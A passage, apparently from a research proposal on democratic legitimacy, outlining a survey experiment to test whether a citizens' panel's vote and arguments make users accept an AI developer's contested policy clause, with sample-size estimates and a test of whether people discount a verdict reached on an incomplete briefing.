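4. The same, with the panel's main arguments on both sides.

If the developer overruled the panel on some clauses, another version could report that. Respondents would rate the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the clause, then give their opinion of the clause again and answer a few factual questions. If their answers vary as much as those in the Irish experiments, the researchers would need about 425 opponents of the clause per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a point out of 10 between versions. Four versions would require 1,700 opponents, or a survey of about 4,250 people if 40 percent of users oppose the clause.

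Comparing the first and third versions would show whether the panel makes the clause easier to accept, and the second would show whether experts have as much effect. The fourth matters most for public justification. If the vote alone worked as well as the vote with arguments, people would mostly be deferring to the panel. If the arguments added something, and respondents could afterward explain the case for the clause, at least some of them would have gained their own reason to accept it.

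The researchers could also test whether people discount a weak verdict. Half of the panel would vote after reading a briefing that left out how often approval requests go unread, and would receive the missing figures only afterward. Some survey respondents would see that first vote with a note about the omission, and others would get the note only at the end of the survey. People who knew about the omission should be less willing to accept the verdict. If they were just as willing, the developer could not cite users' acceptance as a sign that the panel had reasoned well.

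Survey answers may not predict what people do when a clause disadvantages them, so the developer could check several months later how many respondents had stopped using the agent or signed a petition against the clause. It could also check whether those who read the panel's arguments were less likely to do either.
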